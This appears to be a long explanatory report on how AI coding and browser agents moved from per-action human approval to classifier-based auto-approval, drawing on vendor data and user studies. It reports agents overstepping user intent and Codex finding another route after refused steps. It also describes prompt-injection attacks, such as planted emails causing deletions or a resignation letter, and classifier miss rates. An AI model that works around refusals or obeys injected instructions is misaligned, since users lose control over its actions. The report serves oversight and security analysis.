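People who stop approving each action may still watch the agent and step in. Anthropic measured how often users interrupted a "turn", a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. New users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder played down the difference in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

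In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most of the listed reasons concern getting the work done. A user loses little by interrupting an agent that has spent ten minutes writing the wrong program, but can't take back an email the agent has already sent to a customer. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public programming interface are irreversible like this, but approval beforehand is hardest to replace for these actions.

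Anthropic also found that people supervised agents less on harder tasks. People were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, compared with 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may take on more of the complex work. But Anthropic sees only its own part of a customer's system, so it may miss later reviews.

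### Do people read the prompts they keep?

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and Anthropic's figure in August was 97%. These rates alone don't prove that users are careless. If three of every 100 commands were harmful and users refused only those, they would be supervising the agent perfectly and still accepting 97%. Anthropic says most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Testing whether users notice the exceptions requires prompts with a known right answer.

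Anthropic ran such a test and reported it when announcing that a second model would take over most approvals by default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour, and they worked in an environment built for the study instead of on their own projects.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded that 143 of the 1,053 testers refused, or 13.6%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts.

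Approval fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but the group that had answered 50 or more prompts may also have contained more careless testers, because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic's account doesn't give the size of that group or explain how the timing of the swap was chosen. A stronger test would randomly assign testers to see the dangerous command early or late, and count those who stopped before reaching it.

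The setting probably made people less careful too. Testers had no files of their own to lose and were being paid to complete a task. Akhawe and Felt cite a laboratory study of browser warnings in which 80% of participants clicked past a Firefox SSL warning, and 46% of participants said afterwards that they had felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In real use, people clicked past a slightly newer version of the warning only 33% of the time, so the share who turned back was more than three times as high as in the laboratory. The same correction would raise the testers' 13.6% to about 45%, still leaving more than half of the dangerous commands approved. This correction is very rough because Mozilla had also reworded the warning between the two measurements.

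Other features of the test could have made the testers more careful than ordinary users. They were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were obviously dangerous, whereas a prompt injection would more likely produce a command that looked routine. Anthropic also stood to benefit from poor human results, which strengthened its case for the new default. The exact percentage is therefore less certain than the general finding that most people approved a command they should have refused.

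### Studies by independent researchers

Developers' accounts of their own habits fit Anthropic's figures fairly well. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions, and they could choose more than one answer.

| What practitioners said about permission prompts | Share of 107 |
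|---|---|
| They read them carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| They check unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |

Salerno and colleagues think the true share who have become less careful is probably higher, because participants were reporting their own behaviour. They recruited through professional contacts and online forums, so the sample may also include many people with strong views about permissions. The interviews help explain why people become less careful. One developer worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests repeatedly. Another said that approving actions defeated the purpose of an agent meant to save time, because "every 10 seconds I have to click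 something". A third, with three hours to deliver work, would read nothing and just test the result.

Many of the same people had firm limits. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% ruled out email and other personal information, and 56.1% ruled out full administrator access. Users can undo such limits by accident. For example, a developer who would refuse an agent's request to read a password file may have a standing rule that allows every Python command, which lets the agent read the same file through a Python program without asking.

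Users who read prompts carefully may also be unable to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, with a few reports in both groups. In one of the 31, the agent asked to run "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that runs whatever the file contains. The reports are complaints, not a sample of all sessions, so they can't establish whether automatic approval makes accidents more likely. The two problems are different, because a better prompt would not have helped someone who had turned prompts off.

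People did much better in an experiment with short sessions and plain language. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and the other seven were "overreach", such as reading private messages or buying an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass.

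One group approved or refused each action themselves and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9%. A third group first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group blocked only about 40%.

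The third group did worst largely because its members seldom decided anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the prompts appeared, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the first group and 46% in the second. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133. They still felt as much in control as everyone else. Part of the difference in approval rates is because "never" rules kept some actions from reaching a prompt, but this can't explain all of it, since the third group let more overreach through in total.

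Yan's first group caught a far larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did, but the tasks differed in almost every way. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, written in everyday language, and had just answered questions about how they would want an assistant to behave. People could also reasonably disagree about much of the overreach. In the first group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, but only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling. As in the browser studies, people distinguished between requests when there were few prompts and the consequences were clear.

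Yan added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than in a fully randomised trial. The results also come from a single simulated day. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, and over several months, fewer prompts might keep people more attentive.

### Which designs do people override?

Restrictions that rely on frequent prompts hold up worst. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a person's attention as limited and uses a model of fatigue to argue that asking about everything can be less safe than asking about less. The figures from Anthropic's testers can illustrate this. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, with ten dangerous ones spread evenly among them. If it asks about all 200, and the user catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, the user stops 0.8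 of them on average. If it asks only about the 20 actions that look riskiest, and these include eight of the dangerous ones, the user stops about 1.4 on average at a 17% catch rate.

The example depends on the agent picking out the risky actions. If the 20 prompts covered only four of the ten dangerous actions, the user would stop fewer than 0.7 of them on average, and asking about every action would have worked better. Even when the agent chooses well, more than eight dangerous actions are left to other safeguards, so fewer prompts alone can't make up for inattentive users.

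People also treat whole plans differently from single steps. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a user may reject a plan for being inefficient, and people who ask for plans presumably intend to read them. Still, such a high rejection rate means people are considering the content. A plan comes once, when changing course is still easy, and it describes the work in terms the user knows. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most approval prompts in commercial products are a raw command on a single line.

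Approving a plan has its own weakness, since the agent may depart from the plan or encounter a hidden instruction partway through the work. Judging each step can also fail, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out, the information a user needs to judge an action may lie outside the action. Copying a file to a shared folder looks harmless unless the user remembers that the agent made the folder public an hour earlier.

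Requiring extra clicks has a limited effect on whether users bypass a warning. In 2013, Chrome users had to click twice to get past a malware or phishing warning and still did so more often than Firefox users, who had to click once. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision and then click as often as necessary. Felt and colleagues later put the effect of extra steps at between 2% and 15%, depending on how complicated each step is. A soft block therefore remains soft even if it requires two clicks, as Office's did with "Enable Editing" followed by "Enable Content".

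Hard blocks stop the specific action they target. In 2013 about 20% of Chrome's SSL warnings gave the user no way to continue, and in Yan's experiment the few "never" rules blocked all 31 unwanted actions they covered. But users can abandon a product that blocks too much. In an earlier laboratory study that Felt and colleagues describe, some participants asked to switch browsers because they found Firefox's warning too complicated to get past. A user who finds an agent's limits too strict can likewise switch to a rival's agent, or to a bypass mode if the vendor offers one.

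An agent may also get around a block without the user's help. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that, after several of its requests were refused while it was fixing a fault, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, stopped asking and carried on by another route. The developer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the earlier refusals. Agents often look for an alternative when a user refuses a step, which is usually helpful, such as when they finish the task without using a sensitive file. But refusing one command does not necessarily prevent the result the user wanted to avoid. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that vendors let users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

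## What happened to the rule that coding agents ask first?

When Anthropic launched Claude Code in 2025, the agent asked for approval before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) describes this default as "purposefully conservative", but says it kept people from starting a large task and walking away. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and users accepted nearly all the prompts they still got.

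Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second model, instead of the user, decides whether an action may go ahead. Auto mode went from an optional preview to the default in less than five months.

### From preview to default

| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Optional preview for customers on the Team plan |
| Early June | Optional for customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud |
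| 10 July | Optional for all users |
| 14 August | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 28 September | Default in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan and cloud provider |

At first, an administrator had to approve auto mode before a team could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* that the new default took effect on 14 August. So the ask-first default had lasted well over a year.

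Users who had already chosen another default could keep it, though some got a one-time prompt suggesting they switch. Anyone else could return to ask-first mode, which Anthropic calls Manual, by pressing two keys. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) reports happily using auto mode since June but considers the August change different because "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

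In August Anthropic left auto mode optional a little longer for large businesses and cloud customers so that administrators could review it, and planned to make it their default within about a month. The change took just over seven weeks, according to the release notes from Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's guide to permission modes lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions of Claude Code. An administrator can choose a different starting mode for the whole organisation or remove auto mode.

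The change is spreading beyond Claude Code. On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

Anthropic has reversed one step. On 29 September it made auto mode the default for some runs that a script starts with nobody at the keyboard. On 16 October it returned those runs to the old default. Anthropic gave no reason in its release notes.

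### How a second model takes over the approval

The second model is a classifier, meaning that it sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. It doesn't check everything. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order in which Claude Code handles an action:

1. Rules set by the user or an administrator come first. A forbidden command fails, and a command on an "ask" list still produces a prompt.
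2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without any check.
3. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

Auto mode sets aside any standing rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one allowing every Python command. Otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

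The classifier described in March worked in two stages. The first gave a quick yes or no and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the second stage reasoned through the case before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, but the two together blocked 0.4%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages it has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and hidden instructions on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. In the earlier plumber example, the classifier would receive a request for a quote and an email with a bank statement attached, which do not match. It would not receive the review containing the malicious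 instruction. A separate program scans incoming material for hidden instructions and warns the agent about them.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, withholding this material leaves the classifier unable to distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it guessed.

By default the classifier blocks actions that could do serious or irreversible damage. Examples include:

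- downloading code from the internet and running it
- sending sensitive data to outsiders
- deleting large amounts of cloud storage
- changing a live service or giving someone new access rights
- destroying files that existed before the session began

A user can get many of these actions approved by asking for them specifically. Leaking code or passwords belongs to a stricter category that the classifier is supposed never to approve, so a user who wants to do either has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In Manual mode, the user could have approved the same leak with one click on a prompt, so auto mode tightened the restriction on these actions.

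When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to finish the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Users can also approve blocked actions from a list.

Anthropic has kept adjusting these limits, mostly by blocking more kinds of action, but it has relaxed some. Auto mode once blocked any upload straight to a project's main branch, the shared version of its code. It now allows most such uploads and checks what they contain. In March, unattended runs ended after repeated blocks. By September, the agent continued without the blocked action.

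### The evidence for the change

Anthropic published test results both when it introduced auto mode and when it made it the default.

| Test | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous commands blocked (1,053 cases) | 13.6% | 89% |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Synthetic attacks missed, before and after improvements | – | 12%, then 7% |
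| Real cases of overreach missed, March (52 cases) | – | 17% |
| Synthetic data thefts missed, March (1,000 cases) | – | 5.7% |

The planted commands come from the study of paid testers, who were probably less careful than real users. Even so, auto mode did much better than the testers. It blocked 937 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have blocked only six more. Auto mode's results also stayed the same as sessions got longer, while the testers' got worse.

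The second comparison uses real work but is harder to interpret. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from customers who had agreed to share data. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Sessions under manual approval were more than twice as likely to contain unrequested harm scoring at least 7.

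But Anthropic did not report how often its systems flagged each kind of session. If they flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, there would be about six seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and about seven with auto mode, reversing the result. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so its users may have differed from other users in their habits or work. On the other hand, auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm in each one and biases the comparison against auto mode.

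The synthetic attacks came from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted them into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic studied the successful attacks and improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested it on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught, so the improvement seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic studied. The 7% is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, because real agents rarely behave this maliciously.

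Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even in bypass mode, which has no permission prompts or classifier, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves, so the test provides little evidence of what auto mode adds.

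The most important evidence against relying on the classifier is its 17% miss rate, measured on 52 occasions when Claude actually went beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

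Nine misses in a sample of 52 would give 17%, but with so small a sample, random variation alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since improved the classifier, but its August announcement included no new result for this test.

If auto mode misses 17% of the agent's overreach, a user would have to catch more than 83% to do better. Most people in the available studies caught far less, but a careful engineer working on an unfamiliar or delicate system might manage it. Anthropic said in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action. It had designed auto mode for people who were already bypassing the prompts, and for tasks where reviewing every step wasn't worth the trouble. The August default put both careful reviewers and people who bypassed the prompts in auto mode unless they had chosen another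 setting.

Anthropic also warned in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But its advice on isolation changed. In March it advised people to use auto mode in isolated environments. By September it listed the isolation required for auto mode as "None", although it described a sandbox as a useful extra defence.

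### The commercial case

Anthropic has been open about its business reasons. It wrote in August that auto mode made it more practical to leave models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, running for hours. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reported that Claude worked nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default.

Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users also submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Auto mode may not have caused the increase, because these users chose it, and people who hand more work to agents may submit more code anyway. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the extra changes.

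Anthropic also made the new default free. The classifier uses computing power for each action it checks, which customers originally paid for. Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users on 7 August, a week before the switch. According to dsebastien's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, it dropped the charge for Enterprise, API and cloud customers on 19 September, shortly before changing their default too. Anthropic was evidently willing to pay for the check to get people to use it.

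Customers wanted fewer interruptions, but some also wanted a check on the agent's actions. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated approving prompts, but the company considered bypass mode too dangerous for security and legal reasons. Before auto mode existed, Nuro engineer Kai Zhou had started building something similar. His version used a small model to approve routine actions, about 90% of them all, and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Zhou later left an agent running in auto mode from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning.

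The customers Vorwerck interviewed still made exceptions:

- Zhou switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf.
- Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, checks each step himself when an agent works on live infrastructure.
- Evan Magnussen of Garner Health stopped auto mode from approving emails and Slack messages to other people.

Anthropic selected these customers to promote the feature, so they aren't a representative sample. Still, they fit both accounts of commercial pressure, since they wanted the prompts gone but kept or added restrictions where a mistake would be serious or would affect someone else.

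### What rivals did with their defaults

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, started with much the same rule and gave it up earlier. Its original default, "suggest", let it read files but made it ask before changing a file or running a command, according to *Approval Policy & Security*, a 2025 tutorial. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026) associates the old names for Codex's approval modes with guides written before mid-2025.

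By March 2026, Codex relied on a sandbox instead of asking first. According to OpenAI's *Codex*, the agent has no network access by default, and the operating system typically confines it to its current workspace. Inside those limits, it can edit files and run routine commands without approval, but it asks the user when it needs to go beyond them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that Codex always asks before using a connected app for an action the app has marked as destructive.

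A month after Anthropic's preview, OpenAI released its own second-model check, Auto-review, which handles requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review, and would otherwise have interrupted the user | 720 |
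| – approved | 713 |
| – refused, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| – refused, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

OpenAI's reasons closely resemble Anthropic's. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts drive users to grant full access or set overly broad standing rules, and that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission. Auto-review caught 90.3% of their synthetic cases of overreach. Anthropic reported 83% in March, but its cases were real, so the two figures don't show which check is better. OpenAI's testers also misled Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee security or defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

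Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had not made the second model its default by September 2026. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, still recommended "Ask for approval" for most tasks. Desktop app users had to enable Auto-review in settings before they could select it.

But OpenAI had also removed the option closest to the original rule, a policy called "untrusted" under which Codex asked before every command that changed something, even inside the sandbox. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that OpenAI retired it on 20 August, six days after Anthropic's switch. In the forum thread *How to get Codex to ask for approval before making any changes*, a user looked for a way to approve code changes first and wondered whether OpenAI had removed it.

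GitHub Copilot keeps the user more involved than Claude Code does. GitHub (2026) made "assisted permissions" generally available on 26 October. With this setting, a model approves clearly safe requests and the user decides the rest. Claude Code's classifier normally blocks a risky action and leaves the agent to find another way, so the user may never have to decide. Copilot users have to opt in to assisted permissions, and they can instead choose manual approval or allow everything.

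Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, can also run without approvals. Users start it this way with an option called "yolo" and can add a sandbox, according to codenote's *Giving AI Coding CLIs Full Permission to Run Autonomously*.

Among these products, only Claude Code has made a second model's approval the default, so Anthropic wasn't copying a rival's default. Codex did already interrupt its users less, however. The companies have still moved in the same direction within about a year and a half, as one would expect if customers everywhere disliked the prompts.

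### Was the rule dropped or replaced?

The best argument that Anthropic dropped the rule is that its purpose was to let a person decide before the agent acted, and under the new default the person usually doesn't. Claude Code makes edits inside the project folder without approval from either the user or the classifier. Developers can generally undo such edits with version control, software that stores earlier copies of the code, but they find out about a bad edit only afterwards.

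Anthropic has also made it easier to turn off the ask-first rule. Prompts for shell commands in Manual mode now often include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so one click can approve a command and end Manual mode for the session. New prompts may not last long. On 3 November Anthropic added one that appeared before the agent sent the user's email address over the network. Six days later it replaced the prompt with an automatic refusal of a much narrower set of commands, so that scheduled runs would no longer stop.

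One reason to say Anthropic replaced the rule is that auto mode added a check for many users who previously had none. Nearly half of active command-line users had a standing rule that let the agent run almost any code unasked. Auto mode suspends those rules and sends the commands to the classifier. Anyone who switches from bypass mode gains the same check. Anthropic also tested the replacement before making it the default and published the results, including unflattering ones. Microsoft published no comparable measurements when it raised Bing Chat's turn limits.

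Both arguments are partly right because the original rule covered two kinds of action. Anthropic dropped the rule for most file edits and replaced it for shell commands. The replacement probably protects typical users better than prompts did, since those users approved almost everything. It probably protects careful users less well, unless they know about the change and switch back.

The new restriction is also harder for outsiders to track. Anyone could check whether Claude Code asked before running a command, and Anthropic announced the date that default changed. Auto mode's strictness depends on a classifier model and its instructions. Since September, the classifier has run by default on Anthropic's servers, where the company can make it stricter or looser without users installing anything.

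## What happened to limits on agents in browsers and Windows?

A coding agent mostly changes files that a developer can restore, but a browser agent can act in any account its user is signed in to, such as email or online banking, and it reads web pages written by strangers. Vendors therefore launched browser agents cautiously, often limiting access to paying subscribers, blocking certain sites or actions, and making the agent ask the user before it bought something or sent a message.

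| Product and launch | Who could use it | What it blocked | What needed approval | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator, January 2025 | US subscribers to the $200-a-month plan | Banking transactions | Orders and emails | July 2025: became part of ChatGPT and reached cheaper plans |
| Perplexity's Comet, July 2025 | Subscribers to the $200-a-month plan and invited users | – | – | By late August 2025: fixes for a published attack, which researchers got past. October 2025: free for everyone |
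| Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | Financial, adult and pirated-content sites | Publishing, buying and sharing personal data | September 2025: 10,000 users. November: all Max subscribers. December: all paid plans. By August 2026: approves its own safe actions by default in the new side panel. By November 2026: asks before opening financial sites instead of refusing |
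| Agent mode in OpenAI's Atlas, October 2025 | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers with a Mac | Running code, downloading files, installing extensions, using saved passwords | "Many important actions" | October 2025: separate clipboard. December: retrained model. February 2026: optional Lockdown Mode. August: Atlas closes, and its successor can download files but asks before using a new site |
| Windows 11's experimental agentic features, November 2025 | Testers whose administrator turned them on | Most personal files outside six folders | Turning the feature on | About December 2025: agents need consent to open the six folders. June 2026: still off by default |
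| Gemini's "auto browse" in Google Chrome, January 2026 | US subscribers to Google's paid AI plans | – | Purchases and social media posts | Early 2026: researchers find that Gemini in Chrome meets the conditions for an attack across websites |

### Claude for Chrome's wider release

Anthropic released its Chrome extension on 26 August 2025. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* explains that the company wanted feedback from trusted users and that the work was urgent because other browser agents were "already emerging".

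Anthropic also published its results from 123 prompt injection test cases, in which attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, before Anthropic added the safeguards, an email disguised as a message from the user's employer contained an instruction to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene". Claude deleted them without asking the user.

Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" on the day of the launch. He acknowledged that Anthropic had tested an optional autonomous mode, and that by default Claude asked before high-risk actions. But he thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks. He also understood why companies were building such products, given the significant demand.

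Anthropic had said it wanted the success rates "much closer to zero" before releasing the extension more widely. It nevertheless raised the number of users from 1,000 to 10,000 on 16 September, three weeks after the launch, according to its release notes. In November it published a comparison that reported significant progress against an automated attacker, and it opened the extension to all Max subscribers. It added Pro, Team and Enterprise customers on 18 December, making the extension available on every paid plan 114 days after launch, according to updates to its launch post (Anthropic, 2025).

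Willison tried the agent that month. In under two minutes it found a setting he had forgotten in his Cloudflare account, and he called the experience very positive. But he had watched it "like a hawk" and remained deeply skeptical of the whole category.

In 2026 Anthropic made the extension generally available, crediting its improved defences. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the test Anthropic first developed for the pilot now succeeded against its newest models, even without extra safeguards. The company therefore replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional testers.

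| Configuration | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 launch, without new safeguards | 123 cases from the pilot | 23.6% |
| August 2025 launch, with new safeguards | 123 cases from the pilot | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 | Stronger attacks | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Stronger attacks | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the 2026 safeguards | Stronger attacks | 0% |
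| Claude Fable 5 with the 2026 safeguards | Stronger attacks | 0.3% |

The first two rates aren't directly comparable with the rest because the attacks differ. The last four count only attacks that the model encountered. Anthropic opened the extension to all paying customers in late 2025 after reporting progress on the attacks it knew about. The defences of that period later failed against 16.7% of the stronger attacks, which shows that a good test result can become outdated quickly.

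The attack success rate has since fallen from 11.2% to 0.3%. If 1,000 agents read a malicious page, the attacker would now control about three of them, down from about 112. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. Persistent attackers do somewhat better. The Decoder reports that in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases.

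Anthropic loosened the approval rule as well as access. Claude can now approve its own browser actions if a classifier finds them safe and consistent with the user's request, as in Claude Code's auto mode. By August 2026, this was the default in the version of the side panel that runs Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Max and Team customers already had that panel, and Pro customers were due to get it within weeks. At launch, only people who had chosen autonomous mode skipped most confirmations, but in the new panel everyone who keeps the default settings relies on the classifier.

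The older side panel also had users approve a plan listing the websites Claude would visit. The Cowork panel drops the plan, even for people who choose manual approval, and asks them to approve each action instead. This may be a step backwards, because Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions.

Anthropic kept stricter limits on some actions, although its documents differ on purchases. The August permissions guide lists purchases, account creation and permanent file deletion among the actions Claude may never take. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* states that Claude asks before making purchases, as it did at launch.

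Anthropic did loosen its block on financial sites. By November 2026, Claude could open them with the user's permission, while Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still listed adult and pirated-content sites as blocked. Anthropic still strongly advised against using the extension to manage financial accounts, so a customer who followed the advice would notice little difference.

Anthropic is stricter with organisations that use its settings for American health-privacy law. The extension is off for them by default. Even after the account's owner turns it on, Claude can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the general rule.

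### Atlas and the problem OpenAI doesn't expect to solve

OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025. According to OpenAI, anyone with a Mac could use it on a free account, but agent mode was available only to paying customers, as a preview.

OpenAI's release notes for *ChatGPT Atlas* list things the agent could not do at all, such as download files or read saved passwords. According to the notes, OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to ask before many important actions. That protection is weaker because it works only if the model behaves as trained, and prompt injections are designed to make it behave otherwise. Users could also run the agent logged out of their accounts, and a "Watch Mode" was meant to keep them in control on sensitive sites.

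Users published attacks almost immediately. Fortune (2025) reported two days after the launch that one user had hidden "copy to clipboard" commands in a page's buttons. On 28 October OpenAI gave the agent a clipboard separate from the user's. It gave no reason in its notes, but the change would limit this kind of attack.

On 22 December, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that even with such fixes, prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

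The same post describes how OpenAI tried to find attacks before criminals did. It had trained a language model to write hidden instructions and test them in a simulator, which showed how the browser agent would reason and act. The model used these results to improve its next attempt. One of its attacks was an email that told the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter. When the user later asked for help with an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter.

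OpenAI used such attacks to train a more resistant model, which it had already given to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around the model. It left agent mode available but advised users to stay logged out where possible, read confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, doubted that this was enough (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). He said that searching for attacks could catch obvious failures but didn't "change the underlying dynamic". He wanted much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow.

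OpenAI introduced limits of that kind in February 2026, but customers had to opt in. Its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting that turns off or restricts functions an attacker could use to steal data. Web browsing, for example, shows only stored copies of pages, so no request carries the user's information outside OpenAI's network. This protection doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. Users give up a lot of functionality in exchange, since Lockdown Mode limits or switches off live web access, agent mode, file downloads and connections to other apps.

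OpenAI first sold Lockdown Mode to organisations, for people such as executives and security teams, and considered it unnecessary for most users. On 4 June, less than four months later, it began extending the setting to personal accounts. The 2016 policy for blocking Office macros, by contrast, never reached home users. Like that policy, Lockdown Mode protects only those who turn it on.

For everyone else, OpenAI began marking certain functions in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex as "Elevated Risk", and said it would remove a label once its safeguards had improved enough. Meanwhile, an update on 24 February made the Atlas agent more persistent at tedious tasks, such as going through hundreds of emails, any of which could contain hidden instructions.

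### What replaced Atlas

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that Atlas would stop working on 9 August, but it did not give up on browser agents. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, describes the shutdown as part of combining several products into one desktop app. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed users to that app and to a Chrome extension, and promised "a more capable browser experience".

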